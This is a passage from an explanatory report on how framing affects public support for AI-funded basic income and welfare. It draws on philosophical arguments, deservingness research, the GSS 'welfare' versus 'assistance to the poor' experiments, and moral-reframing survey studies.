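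He would pay it even to someone who chose to surf all day. Opponents say the surfer would live off other people's work, and Van Parijs answers that good jobs are scarce resources that people get partly by luck. Suppose a job pays $60,000 and several equally able applicants would have taken it for $45,000. Whoever gets it collects $15,000 of rent, like the owner of the cheap oil well. If the government taxes some of that rent and divides it equally, the surfer receives a share of money that nobody earned by working. The argument would be stronger if AI made good jobs scarcer. A critic can still ask why a person who doesn't want a job should get a share of what jobs are worth. Van Parijs thinks a government that paid only willing workers would favor people who like work over people who like free time.

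The British economist Guy Standing, who writes about people in insecure and short-term work, is more concerned with security and the power of officials. One of his tests of a just policy is whether it strengthens recipients' rights and limits officials' discretion. Programs with work requirements do badly by this standard because a caseworker can decide that an applicant hasn't looked hard enough for a job, while a payment that goes to everyone automatically requires no such judgment.

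Martin Luther King Jr. called for a guaranteed income in *Where Do We Go from Here* (1967) as the most direct way to abolish poverty. He wanted it tied to the country's median income rather than the lowest incomes, and raised as the country grew richer. The term "guaranteed income" still matters to campaigners. In *How to Frame Guaranteed Income Policy* (2021), a literature review from the Jain Family Institute, the researcher Anne Price argues that it recalls older struggles against racial and economic inequality, while "universal basic income" has come to suggest wealthy businessmen such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

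King's guarantee would not necessarily send everyone a check. As the Jain Family Institute points out, a guaranteed income can be free of work requirements and still go only to people below an income limit. Similarly, everyone accused of a serious crime in the United States has a right to a lawyer, but the state pays only for defendants who can't afford one. A universal right to a minimum income could therefore lead to means-tested payments. Justifying a check for a millionaire also requires Standing's claim that officials shouldn't ask about people's incomes at all.

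Human-rights law doesn't settle the matter either. Article 25 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to an adequate standard of living. But it also includes a right to security for anyone who loses their livelihood in circumstances "beyond his control", which is close to the condition supporters of targeted help would impose. Article 23 adds a right to work.

### How a right differs from a share

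A payment promised as a right would not rise or fall with the value of a fund. If AI stocks lost half their value and did not recover, the roughly $1,000 per person that Sanders expects at first, according to Roll Call, would eventually fall to about $500. If Congress had promised the full amount as a right, it would have to raise the other $500 for each resident, or about $168 billion a year, through taxes or borrowing.

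A right can also cover people who have no ownership claim. OpenAI's version of a public wealth fund would send returns "directly to citizens", according to Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake*. A nurse from the Philippines who has worked in Houston for ten years without becoming a citizen would get nothing under that rule. If the payment were a human right, she would have the same claim as her neighbors. An ownership plan could include her too, as Barnes's does by paying all legal residents, but its designers would have to explain how she became an owner.

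The rights argument does not depend on the disputed premises about training data. It would apply even if AI companies had written all their training text themselves, and it would have applied before those companies existed. It therefore gives no special reason to tax them. A government could fund a right to income with a sales tax, and the AI windfall would be only a convenient source of money.

A payment of $150 a year is harder to defend as a right, because nobody can leave an abusive job on $12.50 a month. Paying all 335 million residents $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, the fund would need about $80 trillion, more than eleven times the value Sanders expects. A politician who called the $150 a right would be relying on an argument for a much larger payment.

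### Experiments on the language of rights

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether people support an AI payment more when they hear it called a right. The closest experiments concern public benefits and government help with hardship, and their results give reason to doubt that this framing would win support.

McCorkell and Hinkley (2019), in *Framing the Case for Supporting Immigrants*, summarize several framing experiments that the sociologists Kim Voss, Irene Bloemraad and Fabiana Silva ran on registered voters in California. In 2013 the sociologists showed some voters two opposing statements about rights: that the country should protect everyone's human rights, "even illegal immigrants", or that it should put the rights of citizens first. Other voters read a pair about the economy or about families, and a control group read no statements. The sociologists then asked all the voters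 who should have access to seven public benefits. The statements made little difference overall, though the rights pair raised support among liberals for giving immigrants access. Because voters in the rights group read both sides, the experiment tests the effect of rights language when voters also see an opposing argument, as they would in a campaign.

In 2016 the researchers told voters that some people thought the country had not done enough to uphold civil rights, human rights or American values. Each voter saw only one of these phrases, then read about a woman who was going hungry, was seriously ill without access to health care, or faced sexual harassment at work. None of the phrases significantly raised support for government action. "Civil rights" lowered support compared with "American values", whether the woman was a Mexican American citizen or an undocumented immigrant.

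The same survey casts doubt on how far the public would extend a right to non-citizens. Voters were more likely to agree that a hardship violated civil rights or American values when the woman facing it was a citizen. McCorkell and Hinkley do not report the same gap for human rights. That fits the idea that people have human rights regardless of immigration status, but the phrase "human rights" did not raise support for helping non-citizens.

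The team later tested civil-rights language more widely. In two large survey experiments reported in *Frame Backfire*, Silva, Bloemraad and Voss (2025) found that this language reduced support for government intervention against both unequal treatment and material hardship. Support fell among liberals and conservatives, and among white, Black and Latino respondents. Silva said the reach of the negative effect surprised the team most (Ford School of Public Policy, *Reframing civil rights advocacy to tackle 21st century issues*, 2025).

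Respondents viewed civil rights very positively, but they took the phrase to mean equal treatment, not help with material needs. Silva and colleagues suggest that it also reminded people of the civil rights movement of the 1960s, which made today's hardships seem minor. If they are right, a $150 check would probably seem even less important by comparison than hunger did. The word "right" alone may not call up the same history, though, and none of these experiments involved a regular cash payment.

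People may also have firm ideas about what can be a right. In *Preferences for Rights*, Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin (2024) recruited 1,800 people online to decide how to help low-income tenants in Memphis, and a local nonprofit carried out some of the decisions about lawyers. In one task, participants had $5,000 to spend on ten applicants with yearly incomes from $0 to $36,000. Lawyers cost $500 each, so a participant could give all ten applicants a lawyer, or give each of the five poorest a lawyer and $500 in cash. The researchers also offered options in between, and they repeated the task with health care, bus passes, gym memberships and cash.

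When the help was a lawyer or health care, 43% of participants gave it to all ten applicants, compared with 26% when it was cash or the ordinary goods. Lawyers accounted for most of the difference. Even among participants who were at least 90% sure that a tenant would take cash instead, 55% paid to let the tenant choose a lawyer or health care, compared with 39% for the ordinary goods.

Many people think everyone should get certain things regardless of need, but they are less likely to think so about money. The researchers varied the kind of help but not the use of the word "right", so their results don't show whether calling cash a right would make people as willing to give it to everyone as they are a lawyer. The best-off applicant in the study earned only $36,000, so the findings may not apply to payments to billionaires.

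### Who deserves help

The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria that people use to judge whether someone deserves public help: control, attitude, reciprocity, identity and need. *Who deserves what and why during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans in spring 2021, found that these criteria helped predict which policies people supported, and that people viewed recipients differently depending on the kind of benefit the recipients received.

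The table applies the criteria to two people who would both receive the $150: a millionaire and a call-center worker whose employer replaced her team with AI after she had worked there for 20 years.

| Criterion | What people ask | Displaced worker | Millionaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Did the person cause the hardship? | No, her employer made the decision | There is no hardship to explain |
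| Attitude | Is the person grateful and cooperative? | Yes, if she seems keen to find work | Unclear, though claiming the money may look greedy |
| Reciprocity | Has the person contributed, or will they? | Yes, through 20 years of work and taxes | Probably yes, through much larger tax payments |
| Identity | Is the person one of us? | Yes for most people if she is a citizen, less surely if she is an immigrant | Yes by nationality, perhaps not by way of life |
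| Need | How badly does the person need help? | Badly, after some months without pay | Not at all |

The millionaire does reasonably well on reciprocity and identity, but most people would still find the payment absurd, because a complete lack of need is hard to make up for on other criteria. How people judge the worker depends on details that have little to do with AI. If she turned down a free training course, some people would hold her responsible for her situation. A 22-year-old who never got a first job because AI was doing the entry-level work would do worse on reciprocity than she does, although AI harmed them both.

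The rights argument conflicts with van Oorschot's attitude criterion, by which grateful recipients seem more deserving. A recipient who says "I have a right to this" is refusing to be grateful. Guy Standing would approve, but the refusal makes the person seem less deserving.

The Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues think people make these judgments quickly and mostly without deliberation, by sorting recipients into the unlucky and the lazy. They think this tendency evolved because hunter-gatherers, who shared food, benefited from helping a companion who had found none through bad luck and would probably return the favor, but not one who hadn't tried. The quick sorting is easier to test than its evolutionary origin. In 2014 Lene Aarøe and Petersen reported an experiment on Danes and Americans, whose welfare states are very different. When participants knew nothing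 about a man on welfare, Danes were much more supportive than Americans. When they learned from one or two sentences that he had always worked until an injury stopped him, or that he was healthy and didn't want a job, the two nationalities gave almost the same answers.

This suggests that payments to people whom AI has put out of work could be popular even among people who dislike welfare, since the hardship is so plainly outside the worker's control. A universal payment has no typical recipient, so people have to imagine one, who may be the surfer or the billionaire. Rincón García (2024) argues in *Who's in for no strings* that a universal basic income therefore clashes with the public's ideas of who deserves help, and that it also departs from the benefits people already know. Its advantages, such as cheaper administration and reaching people who never apply for benefits, are harder to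 see.

### A job instead of a check

A *job guarantee* satisfies the reciprocity criterion because the government offers publicly funded work to anyone who can't find a job, and participants visibly earn their wage. Supporters add that work gives people things that cash can't. Lehner (2026), in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, lists structure, social recognition and collective purpose, and traces the idea to the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s, Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, and found that residents borrowed fewer library books even though they had far more free time. Austria later chose the same village for a job guarantee pilot, and long-term unemployed people there proved very willing to work.

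Lehner used a 2021 telephone survey of 1,215 unemployed Austrians to compare a guaranteed job with a guaranteed income. On average, 84% supported the jobs and 62% the income. Randomly chosen groups heard different monthly amounts. At €1,000, the lowest amount and about the average unemployment benefit, 73% supported the jobs and 53% the income. At €2,000, the figures were 91% and 71%, so an income of €2,000 had about as much support as a job paying €1,000.

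The 22-point gap doesn't measure how much people value the dignity of work, because the income would have replaced existing social benefits, while the jobs would have come on top of them. Some respondents may have been protecting the benefits they had. Most people supported both plans, and only between 1% and 6%, depending on the amount, wanted the income and not the jobs. Van Parijs and the supporters of guaranteed work look like opponents in the philosophical literature, but few of these unemployed people saw a need to choose between income and jobs. King also wanted the country to create both.

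AI creates a problem for the dignity argument that did not arise for Jahoda, because the factory in Marienthal had made something people bought. If AI could do a guaranteed job better and more cheaply, the worker would know that the government had kept the task for her sake, and she might feel that she was pretending. This would probably be less of a problem for care of old people, or for the local non-profit work in Lehner's survey, than for office work. A job guarantee also does little for people who are too ill to work or who already look after a relative all day.

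### What each side says against the other

Supporters of universal payments say that targeted help stigmatizes the people who receive it. To pass a means test, a person has to declare herself poor to an official, and often to a shopkeeper or landlord as well. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink et al., 2026) reports that surveys and interviews have found pervasive stigma around poverty and "welfare". Means tests miss people who qualify but never apply, and they can leave a recipient little better off for taking a job. They also respond slowly when income falls. If the call-center worker earned $60,000 last year and lost her job in March, a test based on last year's tax return would turn her away in the months when she most needed help.

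Supporters of targeting reply that universal payments waste money on the rich. In the $150 example, the richest tenth of residents would receive about $5 billion a year. If the government gave that money to the poorest tenth instead, it could double their payment to $300.

Universal payments waste less money than they seem to, because a government can pay everyone and then tax back some or all of the money from people with higher incomes. The Jain Family Institute describes this approach, known as targeting at the back end. If the $150 counted as ordinary income, a millionaire in the 37% federal bracket would return $55.50 of it, and a special tax could recover the rest. The government would then spend no more, on balance, than it would under a means test, and the rich would do the paperwork instead of the poor. But politicians would still have to defend a larger budget and higher taxes on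 paper, and voters might notice the millionaire's check but not the tax that recovered it.

Critics of the rights argument also ask who is bound to pay. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected that a right to goods or services means little until someone specific has a duty to provide them. A dividend has an obvious payer, the fund. For a right to income, the natural candidates are AI companies and the state. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income, according to Fortune (2026). But a company owes tax only while it has something to tax, so if the companies lost money or moved abroad, recipients would have to turn to the government.

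Calling a payment a right may bind the government less than the word implies. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. In 1956 the United States deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party, and the government then stopped his pension. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to Social Security benefits and that Congress can change them. Congress could therefore call an AI payment a right and still cut it later.

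## Does the word "welfare" lower support, or change what people imagine?

Opponents of AI payments could call them "welfare" whatever supporters named them, and polls suggest that this might lower support. Since the 1980s, surveys have found that most Americans want more spending on "assistance to the poor", but far fewer want more spending on "welfare". Researchers disagree about whether people are reacting to the word itself or thinking of different programs when they hear it.

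### One question with two wordings

The main evidence comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), a national survey that NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has run since the 1970s. Interviewers read out a list of national problems, and respondents judge whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. The original list included "welfare", but in 1984 NORC began randomly assigning some respondents to hear "assistance to the poor" instead.

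*That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reported the first results. In 1984, 24.6% of people asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 64.0% of those asked about "assistance to the poor" and 69.3% of those asked about "caring for the poor". In 1985, the figures were 19.3% for "welfare" and 64.7% for "assistance to the poor". Smith, who co-directed the survey, also collected other organizations' polls going back to 1968. On average, support for doing more for the poor was 39 points higher than support for more welfare.

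The gap has lasted. The table's figures come from *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) and differ slightly from Smith's original figures, presumably because of weighting.

| Year | "Too little" on welfare | "Too little" on assistance to the poor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.4% | 63.2% | 38.8 |
| 1994 | 13.1% | 59.3% | 46.2 |
| 1996 | 15.3% | 55.1% | 39.8 |
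| 2008 | 25.4% | 70.2% | 44.8 |
| 2018 | 23.6% | 73.2% | 49.6 |

The gap looks even wider in *net support*, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. If "too much" answers count as opposition, net support in 2018 was -15 points for welfare and +66 for assistance to the poor.

Smith and Son's series ends in 2018, although NORC (2024) kept the welfare question in its 2024 questionnaire. In September 2025, AP-NORC (2025) found that 54% of adults thought the government spent too little on "assistance for those in need" and 22% too much, but it didn't ask anyone about "welfare" for comparison.

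Other wording changes in the GSS had smaller effects. *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1988) found that 67% of respondents in 1985 wanted more spending on "halting the rising crime rate", compared with 58% for "law enforcement". Support was 25 points higher for "solving the problems of the big cities" than for "assistance to big cities". That gap is large, but only the first phrase implies that the spending will succeed.

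### Waste, cheats and taxes

Smith thought "welfare" made people think of waste, bureaucracy and stereotypes such as the "welfare queen", as well as need. The GSS had no questions about government waste, so he looked at views on taxes instead. In most of the surveys he checked, people who wanted less welfare spending were more likely to think their own taxes were too high. Among people asked about "the poor", the pattern was slightly reversed. He took this to mean that "welfare" raises worries about cost that "the poor" does not, but the link was weak and vanished in 1985.

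He found stronger evidence in people's feelings about recipients. In a series of election surveys between 1976 and 1984, Americans rated groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, they rated "people on welfare" 19.5 degrees below "poor people", even though most people on welfare are poor.

Rasinski used the experiment to test why wording changes answers. Many survey researchers believed that loaded words sway people who have no firm opinion. If so, the effect should be concentrated among less educated people and political moderates. Rasinski thought a new word changes what the question means, and so can affect anyone's answer. In 1986 the gap between the two wordings was about 47 points among high school graduates and 34 points among people who had attended college. The smaller gap in the college group fits the older theory, but 34 points is far too large a gap to come only from people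 without firm opinions.

In 1985, men were a little less likely than women to want more spending on welfare, but no less likely to want more assistance for the poor. Rasinski suggested that the words made men and women think of different things. He acknowledged that his evidence was indirect and proposed asking respondents what they had been thinking about.

### Race

In *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Martin Gilens argued that many white Americans oppose welfare because they picture the recipients as Black and believe that Black people don't work hard enough. He found that white people's negative views of Black mothers on welfare predicted opposition to welfare more strongly than equally negative views of white mothers on welfare.

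Gilens used racial attitudes to explain opposition to welfare. They could explain the gap between the two wordings only if they influenced answers about "welfare" more than answers about "assistance to the poor". Smith had tested this with 20 GSS questions about race and found no difference. People with more tolerant views wanted more spending under both wordings, and the association was almost equally strong for each (0.23 for welfare and 0.24 for assistance in 1984, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). He doubted that both phrases, and dozens of others, were code for race.

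Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, found the opposite. They repeated the wording experiment online with 1,590 people and measured "racial resentment" with four questions about whether Black Americans face unfair obstacles or ask for special treatment. The word "welfare" lowered support for spending, and the drop was much larger among people who scored high on resentment. The results were similar whether the race questions came before or after the spending question, so those questions probably didn't cause the effect by making people think about race.

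But the resentment questions aren't only about race. One of them, in the study's online appendix, is whether Black people would do better if they tried harder. Someone who thinks every poor person should try harder would also score high on it and have a reason to dislike welfare.

The effect was also much smaller than in the GSS. Albertson and Jessee scored "too much" as 1, "about right" as 0 and "too little" as -1, and "welfare" moved the average answer by 0.27. The same calculation with the 2018 GSS figures gives 0.81. Their participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, not a random national sample. The size of the wording effect seems to depend a good deal on who answers and how.

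Race and laziness are difficult to separate because the stereotype of a welfare recipient often combines them. To separate them, Zhirkov, Lunz Trujillo and Myers (2023), in *Measuring Support for Welfare Policies*, used a *conjoint experiment*, a survey that varies features at random to measure each one's effect. They showed 1,271 white Americans 30 invented people each and asked how typical each person was of welfare recipients. Employment status affected their ratings most. In the team's earlier study, white people who pictured recipients as unwilling to work were more likely to oppose welfare, while picturing them as Black made little difference. That study had measured opposition partly with statements about recipients' character, such as whether they could get by if they tried. When the researchers asked about spending instead, picturing recipients as Black did predict opposition, though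 only among racially conservative respondents. The two studies' estimates were not reliably different, so the second qualifies the first but does not refute it.

### Different names for different programs

Smith and Gilens both explain why people might like a program less when it is called "welfare". The political scientists Gregory Huber and Celia Paris tested whether "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" make people think of the same programs. In *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption in Question Wording Experiments* (2013), they asked people which programs each term covered. People were much more likely to count soup kitchens, homeless shelters and food banks as "assistance to the poor" than as "welfare".

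A woman who wants more money for food banks and less for cash benefits can therefore answer "too little" to one wording and "too much" to the other without contradicting herself. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* raises a similar possibility. Most people who hear "welfare" think of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a cash program that makes up a tiny part of U.S. social spending, and they may support the rest.

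If Huber and Paris are right, the GSS gap combines a framing effect with ordinary differences of opinion about different programs. Differences between programs can produce gaps this large. Smith cites a 1968 Gallup poll in which 32% of Americans backed welfare payments of up to $3,200 for a family of four, while 77% wanted the government to guarantee enough work to earn the same amount. If "welfare" suggests money without work and "assistance to the poor" suggests a hot meal or a bed for the night, people could answer the two questions very differently without any special dislike of the word "welfare".

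Knowing which programs people have in mind doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the programs and how much from the word. People may dislike the word first, and then decide that the programs they like don't count as welfare. Smith found that support for food stamps was as low as support for welfare, or lower. Since food stamps pay for food, this is evidence against the idea that people object only to cash.

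### An experiment that found no difference

In June 2024 the polling company YouGov ran a similar experiment and got a very different result. For *Government Welfare* (2024), YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether the government provided too much, not enough or the right amount of "welfare" to each of 25 groups, replacing "welfare" with "assistance" for half of them. For "people who are poor", 55% of the welfare half and 56% of the assistance half chose "not enough". YouGov found no significant difference and reported both halves together.

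The word also made little difference in questions that mentioned no particular group. Among respondents asked about "welfare", 37% thought about half or more of recipients were claiming fraudulently, compared with 35% of those asked about "assistance". The shares who thought most recipients belonged to racial minorities were 31% for "welfare" and 33% for "assistance". If "welfare" still brought fraud and race to mind more than "assistance" does, the two groups' answers should have differed more.

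The two surveys asked different questions:

| | General Social Survey | YouGov, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Words compared | "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" | "Welfare" and "assistance" |
| Who gets the help | "The poor" in one wording, nobody specified in the other | The same group in both wordings |
| What people judge | How much money the country spends | How much help the group receives |
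| Who answers | A random national sample, mostly in person through 2018 | Members of an online panel that people choose to join |

The GSS experiment replaces "welfare" with "assistance" and also adds "to the poor". YouGov changed only the noun, and the effect nearly disappeared. The simplest explanation is that much of the GSS gap arises because people picture a more sympathetic group when they hear "the poor" than when they hear "welfare". Opinions also varied widely by recipient in YouGov's combined sample, where 67% thought veterans got too little and 22% thought immigrants did. That 45-point difference is about as large as the GSS gap.

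YouGov's result has other possible explanations. "Government assistance" may have become a polite synonym for "welfare", in which case both halves of the sample would have understood the question in much the same way. People may also think of their taxes when asked how much money the country spends, but not when asked how much help a group receives. It's less likely that "welfare" has lost its bad reputation since 2018, because Albertson and Jessee used the older wording and still found an effect.

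Specifying the recipients may not always remove the effect of the word "welfare". In two Gallup surveys from the 1970s that Smith cites, only 25% to 29% of Americans wanted to increase a "welfare program to help low-income families". But no respondents heard the same program described as assistance, so the surveys can't show how much the word mattered.

YouGov's experiment also had only about 555 people in each half, so the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly 7 points. That is small enough to rule out anything like the GSS gap but too large to rule out a 5-point effect, which could decide a close referendum on an AI fund.

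### A payment with no recipients yet

An AI dividend has no recipients, caseworkers or fraud scandals yet, so people who hear about it have to associate it with something they already know. If opponents called the $150 payment "welfare", many Americans would probably think of the programs they already dislike. The GSS offers less reason to think "dividend" would raise support, because it compares an unpopular word with a sympathetic phrase and has no neutral wording. A politician can learn from it which name to avoid, but not which name would win more support than a plain description.

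For an effect as large as the GSS gap to carry over, the name would also have to leave people unsure who gets paid. YouGov's results suggest that the name would matter much less to voters who had heard that every resident would receive $150. It would therefore matter most early in a campaign, and only while voters didn't know the details or didn't believe them.

Racial stereotypes would matter only if people pictured a particular group receiving the money, which is harder to do when everyone gets the payment than when it is means-tested. Opponents could still draw attention to the least popular recipients, and 45% of YouGov's respondents already thought immigrants got too much help.

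Huber and Paris's account suggests that "dividend" could win support by implying that a program pays everyone from company profits. If the money went only to poor families, or came from ordinary taxes, opponents would have good reason to correct that impression.

The name of an AI payment would also have to keep its good reputation. Net support for "welfare" rose from -49 in 1994 to -19 in 2000. Smith and Son attribute part of the rise to the welfare reforms of the mid-1990s, which suggests that a name's reputation depends partly on the program behind it. Congress renamed food stamps the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) in 2008, but in November 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 40% of registered voters thought the government spent too much on SNAP and 19% too little. If an AI dividend became known for fraud or missed payments, voters could come to see "dividend"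 much as they now see "welfare".

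## Can a better description win over opponents of basic income?

The experiments on "welfare" compared phrases that may have made people think of different programs. Researchers who study universal basic income can mostly avoid this problem because they give everyone the same short description of who would get the money and on what terms, then give some people an argument for the policy.

Most of the American experiments try to persuade conservatives. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of liberals favored basic income and 84% of conservatives opposed it. A common technique is *moral reframing*, which means defending a policy with values its opponents already hold. For example, an environmentalist might tell conservatives that keeping rivers clean is patriotic.

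### The appeal to freedom

*Mitigating welfare-related prejudice and partisanship among U.S. conservatives with moral reframing* (Thomas, Walton and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments that tested descriptions of basic income with 1,888 American adults. Describing the policy's unusual features did not produce support across party lines or overcome negative stereotypes of the recipients. But conservatives became less opposed when the description presented the payment as a way to advance financial freedom.

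Reading about freedom raised conservatives' support by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.46). If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the average conservative who read about freedom was more favorable than about 64% of those who didn't. That is a respectable effect for a change of wording, but conservatives can be less opposed to a policy and still not support it. Negative stereotypes of recipients also fell, by 0.27 standard deviations.

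In an early experiment from the same research program, reported in *The Meaning of Money Matters*, Thomas, Otis and colleagues recruited 628 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some read only the details of a basic income. Others read about a "Financial Freedom" policy that would give people autonomy and get the government out of their decisions, or a "Social Security for All" policy that would keep people financially stable and protect them from job losses. Conservatives who read only the details opposed the policy, but those who read about freedom supported it on average. The security argument had no significant effect on them. Liberals strongly supported the policy whatever they read.

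The researchers had expected both values to appeal to conservatives. The one that failed resembles the usual argument for AI payments, that people will need protection if AI takes their jobs. It also used the name of one of the country's most popular programs.

This experiment comes close to comparing two names, but it presented each with its own reasons, so it can't show what either name would do alone. It does give some reason to think that "freedom" helped Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" test well. A researcher could separate the effects of the words by describing the same payment to four groups, using a different name for each group: "basic income", "freedom income", "dividend" or "freedom dividend".

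Thomas and colleagues wanted the early result repeated with a representative sample of voters before anyone used it in a campaign. The three later experiments didn't use one. An earlier version of the 2022 paper, *Narratives of freedom reduce conservative opposition to a universal basic income policy*, describes all three groups as convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit.

### Two conservative arguments that changed nothing

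In September 2021, a researcher recruited 2,530 American adults through the online survey marketplace Lucid to test two other arguments designed for conservatives. Everyone read that the government would pay each person the same monthly income to cover essential living costs, whether or not they worked. They also read that taxes would fund the payment, which would replace many other benefits.

A control group read nothing more. One group also read that the payment would "create a level playing field" by empowering poor households, and make people more self-reliant. Another read that it would "limit government" by cutting or replacing some existing programs for the poor, which would reduce bureaucracy.

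Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6. Among the 632 conservatives, the average was 1.28 in the control group, 1.36 among those who read about opportunity and 1.39 among those who read about limited government. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researcher found similar results after excluding inattentive respondents, defining conservatives more strictly, and using people's own descriptions of their politics.

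When explaining their answers in their own words, nearly half of the conservatives worried that the payment would discourage work or raise taxes, whichever text they had read. Few disputed that it would make opportunities more equal or shrink the bureaucracy. They seem to have accepted these arguments but considered them irrelevant.

### Why the results differ

The gap between these results is too large to confidently attribute to chance. The averages from September 2021 imply that neither argument raised conservatives' support by more than about 0.26 standard deviations, while Thomas and colleagues estimated that the freedom narrative raised it by 0.27 or more.

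The early freedom text focused on what recipients could do with their lives, though its promise to get the government out of people's decisions made it sound like an argument for limited government. The limited-government text was about how the state would run its programs, which can appeal to a conservative who still dislikes the payment. Both of the 2021 arguments also mentioned the poor, which may have reminded conservatives of welfare programs they already opposed. Thomas and colleagues thought the freedom text worked partly by avoiding thoughts of laziness.

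The amount of argument may also matter. The 2021 researcher added two sentences, deliberately vague so that they would convey no new facts. That isn't much to counter a description that has just mentioned taxes and people who don't work. The samples also came from different websites, although it isn't obvious why that would produce an effect on one and none on the other.

Party loyalty is another possible obstacle. In the 2021 experiment, 75% of conservatives thought Democratic politicians were more likely to support a basic income, though none of the texts mentioned a party. They apparently inferred this from the policy itself rather than from Yang's campaign, since in a small pilot survey only 23 of 47 conservatives had heard of universal basic income, and none connected it with him.

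This helps explain why conservatives are hard to persuade, but not why the freedom argument persuaded some of them, since they could have made the same guess about the party. Perhaps a text about freedom sounds less like something a Democrat would write. An experiment that randomly assigned people from one sample to read the freedom, opportunity or limited-government argument would resolve much of this uncertainty.

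Moral reframing in general also has a weaker record than its best-known successes suggest. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, published in November 2025, argues that an influential set of earlier experiments was inconclusive. The researchers who designed them expected conservatives to ignore arguments about harm and fairness, so they didn't set out to test that assumption. In another experiment the paper discusses, researchers rewrote political positions as single sentences of moral language. These sentences moved both liberals and conservatives toward liberal positions, but moved only conservatives toward conservative ones.

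### Arguments against a payment

Opponents usually respond when supporters describe a basic income, so Jordan, Ferguson and Haglin (2022) tested arguments on both sides in *Measuring and Framing Support for Universal Basic Income*. In November 2019, 3,600 Mechanical Turk users read that the policy guarantees people money from their government "regardless of need, qualification, or work". They then read up to two arguments, the first about the policy's practical effects and the second about values. Each argument could be for the policy, against it or left out, which made nine combinations.

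| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Practical effects | It would "help solve unemployment problems caused by increasing automation" | It would be "much too expensive to implement on a broad scale" |
| Values | It would "help make society more fair by reducing income inequality caused by automation" | It would "encourage laziness by rewarding someone for not working" |

Neither argument for the policy raised support in any political group. On a five-point scale, the objection about expense lowered support by about 0.4 points among conservative Republicans, almost 0.6 among conservative independents and 0.7 among conservative Democrats. The objection about laziness lowered it by about 0.4 points among conservative independents and 0.6 among conservative Democrats, though these estimates are less certain. Neither objection persuaded liberals. Conservative Republicans may have moved less than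 conservative Democrats because they had less support to lose.

In the experiment, conservative Democrats who read both objections rated the policy at about 2.25, while those who read only that it was too expensive rated it at about 2.9. Those who read the fairness argument along with the objection about expense also rated it at about 2.9, so the fairness argument did not offset the objection.

This is worrying for supporters of AI payments, because both failed arguments were about automation. Those arguments may be more persuasive now, since few people in 2019 had seen software do their own job.

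The two arguments also weren't tested on quite equal terms, which may account for part of the difference between the two sides. The description left out the cost, so the objection about expense gave people new information, while the argument about automation repeated the reason advocates usually gave at the time. In September 2021, everyone read in the description that taxes would pay for the program, and conservatives rated it very low from the start.

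An objection can also have more force against one program than another. *Work disincentive perceptions and welfare state attitudes* reports that in South Korea, the same warning about discouraging work affected support for means-tested and universal payments differently. Its effects also depended on respondents' own economic position. Either American objection would be harder to make against a $150 check from a public fund, since $150 is too little to quit a job for and the money wouldn't come from income taxes. The payment's design would give it that advantage, whatever it was called.

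### Arguments that opponents wrote themselves

Johnson, Johnson and Nettle (2022) studied Britain's "red wall", a group of constituencies in Wales, the Midlands and the north of England, in *Are 'red wall' constituencies really opposed to progressive policy?* Labour had held most of these seats for decades and then lost them to the Conservatives, and many politicians concluded that voters there had conservative values that ruled out ideas like basic income.

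The researchers first surveyed 858 people in the northern English seats in June 2021. Everyone read that each adult citizen would receive a monthly payment that met their basic needs, followed by an argument for it based on either health or economic benefits. Average support was about 72 out of 100 with either argument. Homeowners responded better to the health argument, and people who didn't own a home responded better to the economic one. Nobody read the description without an argument, so the survey doesn't show how much either one helped.

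They then asked 20 people who strongly opposed the policy to write arguments that might persuade people like themselves. They assembled six texts of 160 to 180 words each from these arguments and showed all six to 105 other opponents, who had all rated their support at 30 or below. This group's average rating rose from 15.6 to 47.0.

A rise of 31 points is far larger than anything in the American experiments, and several things probably inflated it:

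- The researchers had no comparison group that read nothing or read something else.
- They selected people for their unusually low ratings, and people chosen that way tend to give less extreme answers when asked again, whatever happens in between.
- The participants read six arguments in favor and none against, then said how much their views had changed, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.
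- The 20 writers did not include people who opposed the policy because of its cost, which was the objection that did the most damage in the American experiment by Jordan and colleagues.

Even so, people who were strongly opposed at first ended up close to the middle of the scale, and the arguments probably caused at least some of this shift. The texts mostly described practical benefits, and Johnson and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that politicians must appeal to voters' abstract values. One of the best-rated texts said that the payment would provide security, and another that it would be more efficient than existing benefits. Similar arguments had failed with American conservatives.

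The British description also stated that the policy's "supporters come from across the political spectrum". American conservatives had no such reassurance and guessed that the policy belonged to the Democrats. An experiment that gave that sentence to only half of the readers, and changed nothing else, would show how much party matters.

### The same argument in front of different people

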